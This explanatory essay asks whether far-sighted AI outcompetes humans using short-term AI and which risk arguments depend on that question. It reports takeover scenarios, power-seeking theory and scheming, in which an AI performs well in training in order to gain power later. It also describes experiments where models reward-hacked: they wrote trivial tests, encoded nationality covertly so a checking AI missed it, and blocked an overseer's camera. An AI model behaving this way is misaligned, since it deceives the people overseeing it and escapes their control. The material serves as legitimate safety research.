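An AI might not need better long-term plans than people have. Sam Marks, another commenter, suggested that an AI unable to predict the distant future might gather money and influence, which are useful for almost any goal. This would look like ordinary business success until the AI had enough power to overwhelm everyone else. Another reply described an AI that relied on its superior engineering skills to break into computers and build the technology it needed to survive without people.

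Marks also questioned whether an AI needs a long-term goal to behave as if it had one. It could repeatedly write a plan for maximising a company's long-run profit, carry out the first step and start again. Each task would be short, but together they would serve a distant aim. Edelman called this a middle case, closer to long-term AI. The simulated planners in *HaM-World* similarly used short plans to pursue long-run rewards.

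Edelman asked why an AI with no special talent for planning should be more likely to take over than an ambitious human with short-term AI. Marks agreed that such a human might succeed too. Edelman concluded that the same defences could work against both, including cooperation among those at risk and the threat of retaliation.

Christiano was less hopeful, because people would depend on AI systems to enforce those defences. If the most effective systems all had long-term goals and could achieve them together, they might side with one another. They would then be competing against everyone else, and the humans in Barak and Edelman's first firm could no longer count on their AI staff. Even so, Christiano considered an AI takeover unlikely, putting the probability at about 10% to 20%.

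### Forecasting results since 2022

AI forecasters have improved enough to test part of the argument. The benchmark ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that language models still trailed the superforecasters in October 2025, with an average squared error of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters.

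The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, and that one, from Cassi AI, ranked above their median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

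Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, questioned what the market scores measure. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price, which is already a forecast. Of the 527 entrants tested by August 2026, 442 did worse than that price. With 527 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 26 would look significant by luck, and once Dominus allowed for this, no entrant reliably did better than the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An entrant that copied the price would therefore have been very hard to beat.

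These results fit Barak and Edelman's picture fairly well, because AI has advanced quickly on questions whose answers are known within months. A tie with the best human forecasters might mean that both are near the limit of what anyone can predict that far ahead, or that AI is improving rapidly and about to pull ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that superforecasters' accuracy is only a human reference point, so AI may still exceed it.

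None of this tests the claim about decades. Nobody can score a ten-year forecast made by a 2026 model until 2036, when the model will be long out of date. Asking it to forecast the past decade doesn't help much, because its training data already describe what happened. Researchers could use an old model whose training data ended years ago, but it would be a much weaker forecaster than current models.

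A useful experiment that could start now would have AI systems and superforecasters forecast the same quantities, such as a company's sales or a country's energy use, one month, one year and five years ahead. Barak and Edelman's sketch implies that any AI lead should grow at first and then shrink towards zero as the forecasts reach further ahead. A lead that kept growing would be strong evidence against it. The firm experiment needs a different test, because managers, unlike forecasters, can correct mistakes along the way. The business simulations come closer to such a test, but they compared AI managers with each other and with fixed rules, not with human executives assisted by short-term AI.

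## Which AI risk arguments depend on the premise

Barak and Edelman doubted that AI with long-term goals would outcompete people who use short-term AI. If they are right, some arguments about AI risk lose an essential premise, while others are barely weakened. According to selection arguments, competition will spread harmful AI systems. According to power-seeking arguments, a capable agent will gather resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with most goals. According to scheming arguments, an AI might behave well during training in order to gain power afterwards.

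| Argument | What has to be true | Where competitive advantage comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | AI systems differ, people copy the successful ones, long-horizon systems keep succeeding, and nobody stops the process | Long-horizon systems have to outdo short-horizon ones again and again |
| Power-seeking | A capable agent has a distant goal, more options or resources would help it, and it can get them | The agent has to overcome whoever opposes it, perhaps only once |
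| Scheming | An AI understands its training, has a goal that reaches beyond it, and expects good behaviour to serve that goal | Rivalry may push developers to train AI for long-term goals |

### Selection among firms and AI systems

The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems can easily meet all three. Developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells. According to the selection argument, the fastest-spreading systems may include some that deceive people or resist removal.

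Anyone who expects selection to favour far-sighted AI also has to show that foresight remains an advantage over time. Suppose far-sighted and short-sighted systems start in equal numbers, and the far-sighted ones multiply 10% faster each round. After 100 rounds, they outnumber the others by about 14,000 to one. If they instead multiply 10% faster in half the rounds and 10% slower in the other half, they end up with only 38% of the population. The second pattern is a real possibility, since in both Heller's model and Brock and Hommes's market model, foresight loses some of its value as it spreads.

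However, harmful traits can spread without foresight. A company may keep an AI system that it has connected to all its other software only because removing it would be expensive, even if the system has no goals about its own future. So if long horizons bring no advantage, the selection argument still gives a reason to expect systems that are hard to remove, but not systems with distant goals.

Assadi makes a broader argument of this weaker kind in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. In what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The historical example is farming, which fed more people per acre than hunting and gathering. Farmers therefore tended to win fights over land without needing to look thousands of years ahead, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced.

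Assadi describes three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many countries, or a military advantage for defenders so large that a community could safely ignore its competitors. If competition is bound to take over without any of them, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

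where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Someone who put these at 80%, 70% and 60% would have to accept a probability of at least 34%, less an allowance for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. None of the three terms depends on whether patient agents beat impatient ones.

Foresight might even help people escape competition. Assadi discusses the idea that a group could compete as hard as everyone else for now, then pursue its own values once it was safe from attack. The group would need a very long goal horizon and a willingness to give up present consumption. Defenders would also have to eventually gain an advantage over attackers, which is uncertain.

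Rapid technological change may weaken selection too. A practice takes time to spread, and it may stop being an advantage if technology changes first. Assadi uses this to explain why so many uncompetitive practices survive in the modern world, and expects selection to strengthen again if progress slows. AI systems might be an exception, because developers can replace them far faster than countries replace their institutions.

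### One agent with a distant goal

The power-seeking argument does not depend on competition between agents. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study a single agent that always finds the best plan for its goal. They define the power of a position as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals, and then examine which actions are best for most goals.

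Suppose an agent stands at a fork. On the left is a room that it can never leave. On the right is a corridor that takes k steps to walk and ends at n rooms, and the agent can settle in whichever it likes. We don't know the agent's goal, so let each room and each step of the corridor give a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, which the agent knows in advance. The chance that going right is the better choice is

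1/2 + γᵏ × (n/(n+1) − 1/2)

The best of n random rewards averages n/(n+1), compared with 1/2 for the single room on the left. With discount factor γ, the share of the agent's total weight that falls after the corridor is γᵏ.

| Discount factor γ | 2 rooms, 1 step away | 100 rooms, 1 step away | 100 rooms, 10 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 74.5% | 50.0% |
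| 0.9 | 65.0% | 94.1% | 67.1% |
| 0.99 | 66.5% | 98.5% | 94.3% |

A completely myopic agent is as likely to go left as right, even if going left cuts it off from many other rooms. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 cares about options one step away but hardly at all about options ten steps away. So how long a horizon must be to make power attractive depends on how far away the power is. If the room on the left represents being switched off, a patient agent will usually avoid it, whatever its goal.

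Turner and colleagues proved two general results of this kind. One holds for every discount factor, but only if the side with more options contains an exact copy of the other side. In the example, the left room would need a corridor of the same length in front of it. Swapping the rewards of matching places would then turn any set of rewards that favours going left into one that favours going right, so left could never be better for most sets.

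The other result covers many more environments, but only for an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. In Pac-Man, for most possible goals, including ones quite unlike the game's own score, such an agent would avoid being caught by a ghost because being caught leaves it stuck in one final state. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents with discount factors close to 1 also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

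More power isn't always worth having, even for a perfectly patient agent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the move to the lower-power position is best two thirds of the time, because gaining the extra power is a detour for most goals.

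Larger gaps separate these theorems from real AI. Developers don't choose goals at random, and no trained system finds the best plan every time. The theorems also assume that the agent knows exactly how its world works. An agent with a poor model might misjudge which options are worth keeping, as Jiang and colleagues' long-horizon planners misjudged their random problems. Still, the theorems support the basic intuition that an agent can seek power without any special desire for it, as long as its goal lies far enough ahead.

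The agent in these theorems has no opponents, but people would oppose an AI that tried to take over, so competitive advantage would matter then. Barak and Edelman's case for humans with short-term AI is a reason to think such an attempt would fail, but not a reason to think that no AI would try. An AI could also lose most contests with these people and still do great harm by winning one.

### Goals that outlast training

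In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer has to understand how its developers are training it. It also needs a goal that extends beyond the training episode, the period over which training pushes it to get good results, and it has to expect that doing well in training will help it reach that goal.

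Suppose developers train an AI on hour-long tasks and reward only what it achieves in that time. One version's goal is to finish the task, and it scores 10. Another version's goal is for a certain company to be rich in ten years, so it spends part of the hour on that and scores 8. Training will tend to weaken the ten-year goal. But if the second version comes to understand its training, it may do the task as well as it can to protect its goal, as in Christiano's second route to long-term AI. It then also scores 10, so its score no longer causes training to weaken the goal.

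In this story the goal appears by chance before the AI understands its situation. Carlsmith also considers whether training might create such a goal in an AI that already does. Many different long-term goals would motivate good performance, so turning the AI into a schemer might be the easiest way to raise its score.

Both stories are about what training produces. The two versions of the AI don't compete for customers, and the ten-year goal survives training without making the AI any better at its work. So we can't learn much about how likely scheming is from evidence that patient firms or players beat impatient ones.

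Competition matters one stage earlier, when developers decide what to train for. Carlsmith expects them to have incentives to build AI that optimises over long periods, and thinks this makes scheming more likely. If such AI were only slightly more useful than AI that optimises over shorter periods, those incentives would be weaker. Developers could then train on shorter tasks, which Carlsmith suggests as a fairly simple way to reduce the risk.

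Scheming may also be a poor strategy. Training might keep changing the AI's goals however well it performs, in which case behaving well would not protect them. The AI also has to care about outcomes as far ahead as the payoff. An AI that cares only about the next month has no reason to wait two years for a chance to take power, even though a month may be far longer than a training episode. And a schemer has to keep working out how each task serves its plan. If that extra thinking lowers its score from 10 to 9.9, training would slightly favor an AI without the plan, and developers could widen that gap by giving the AI less time to think. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed AI that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and was trained using standard methods on varied, long real-world tasks.

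However, short-term goals don't rule out deception. An AI that wants only a high score in the current episode may still pretend to share its developers' aims, or even try to escape their control, if that would raise the score. Carlsmith notes that this is especially concerning when episodes are long.

### Building a short-sighted agent

Koen Holtman's 2021 paper on counterfactual planning describes one way to build useful AI without distant goals. The agent plans in a model of the world that its designers have deliberately made inaccurate, then carries out the chosen action in the real world. In the short-horizon version, the model ends after a fixed number of steps, so nothing that happens later can affect the agent's choice. If the model ends after an hour, the agent has no reason to disable an off switch that people might use tomorrow. For the same reason, it wouldn't repair a machine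 to prevent a breakdown tomorrow, so it would be bad at managing anything that needs long-term upkeep.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the safety of a short horizon without this drawback. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, want to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. They are mainly concerned with hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these because it credits each action with all the reward that follows. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the AI to choose each action for

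immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer may be a person or another AI system, but has to judge the action without seeing how it turns out.

Approval serves much the same purpose as a planner's value function. But a value function learns from the rewards that actually followed, so it would give credit to a trick that raised them. An overseer who can't see why a strange action would be useful gives it no credit, even if it would work. The AI can still carry out long projects, but only through steps that make sense to the overseer.

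In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to be run against them. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. Suppose a thorough set of tests and a trivial set are equally correct, but the code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training then favours the trivial set. Under MONA, the reward for the code doesn't count towards the choice of tests, so training gives the model no incentive to prefer trivial ones.

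The results largely matched this prediction. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model often wrote the same easy test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. It received more measured reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In the second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only its summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The MONA model averaged about that, while the ordinary model scored more because it had learned to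 hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh woman whose income barely exceeded her expenses, it described her debts as very low relative to her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that she had very little money left over. A second AI checked the summaries for references to nationality and almost never flagged any.

The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes that an agent can push into a hole. A camera ends the game after the first box goes in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score with both. The further ahead the agent optimised, the more likely it was to learn this trick. When approval was less accurate, the agent also had to optimise further ahead to do the task well, so there was a trade-off between safety and performance.

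MONA stops working if the overseer judges actions by their results. In another version of the loan experiment, a separate, fixed model made a decision from each summary, and the overseer's approval depended on whether that decision was correct. The AI soon learned to slant its summaries to influence the other model, and nationality again affected the decisions.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, and any AI trained this way has an incentive to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge, which may be difficult with a very capable system. An AI might also have picked up long-term goals elsewhere in its training, and MONA wouldn't necessarily remove them.

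### What short-sightedness would cost

Whether a developer could use MONA without losing customers depends on how much it reduces performance. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary one. In the programming experiment, this didn't hurt customers, because the ordinary model earned its extra reward with worse code. But when the reward measures exactly what people want, as in the board game Go, earning less of it means performing worse. The program AlphaGo once played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance.

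In theory, the loss depends on the overseer. With perfect approval, MONA finds the best possible strategy. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the AI does at least as well as the expert. That could be enough for a business that wants software as good as its best engineers would write, but it might not be against a rival whose AI finds profitable strategies that no engineer understands. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think developers can still notice and correct most reward hacking. They regard MONA as a way to prepare for much more capable AI.

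A follow-up suggests that good approval may be hard to produce. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer in the box-pushing task with simple statistical models that had learned to recognise intended behaviour and hacking from examples. The table compares the best result with figures that the original researchers had released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
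|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, Heath's agent didn't hack, but it rarely managed to push even one box into the hole. That isn't strong evidence of safety, because such an agent is unlikely to learn a trick that takes two boxes. The best run also had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath mostly ran each version once. More training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back.

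None of these experiments had a short-sighted agent compete with a far-sighted one. Farquhar and colleagues built a series of auctions between two AI bidders, but both bidders were trained the same way. The researchers expected bidders with ordinary training to realise that each would value the item more in exactly half of the auctions, and to take turns winning for a penny. If the two would pay up to $10 and $6, the winner gains about $4 by bidding competitively and $9.99 under such a deal. The bidders tried such deals, and some signalled their limits through their opening bids, but they always went back to bidding against each other, as the MONA bidders did. The researchers suspect a problem with the training and treat the result as inconclusive. If far-sighted bidders learned to collude, they would earn more than short-sighted ones at the seller's expense.

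A far-sighted AI could be more profitable for its owner without being more useful to society. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year with a short-sighted AI and $110 million with a far-sighted one, but the far-sighted one has a 5% chance each year of causing $300 million of damage, an average of $15 million a year. If the company has to pay for all the damage, the far-sighted AI leaves it with $95 million a year on average, so the short-sighted AI is the better choice. If the company pays for only a third, the far-sighted AI leaves it with $105 million and is the better choice. Developers may therefore be able to afford short-sighted AI under strict liability laws but not under lax ones.

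### Restricting long-term planning agents

In Science in 2024, Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that they control the resources needed to make them. Their main reason was that tests can't establish whether such an agent is safe. A capable agent that recognises a test may behave well until it ends, and one that doesn't behave well might do serious damage during the test.

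One objection to the ban is that regulators would struggle to say which systems it covers. A MONA agent optimises one step at a time but can carry out a years-long plan if its overseer approves of each step. A company could also pursue a ten-year plan through the repeated short tasks that Marks described. A ban that covered these uses would prohibit much ordinary business planning, but one that exempted them might miss some dangerous systems. Regulators could instead look at how developers train a system, especially whether they reward it for results that come long after its actions.

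Enforcement is a separate problem, and it depends heavily on the competitive premise. If long-term agents bring only a small advantage, countries give up little by banning them, and the ban could hold without much policing. If the advantage is large, every country has a strong reason to cheat, and the ban would need the kind of world government or close coordination that Assadi describes. Countries have coordinated before, for example to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Assadi also mentions a proposal that countries deposit large sums when they sign a treaty and lose the money if they break it.

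Inspectors would still have to find out who was cheating. In a 2015 contest that Assadi describes, programmers wrote code for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The code had to look honest to expert judges while secretly helping one side cheat. A country could have made the winning program accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, and so claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Checking the goals of a large neural network would be much harder than checking that program, which was short and written in a language the judges could read.
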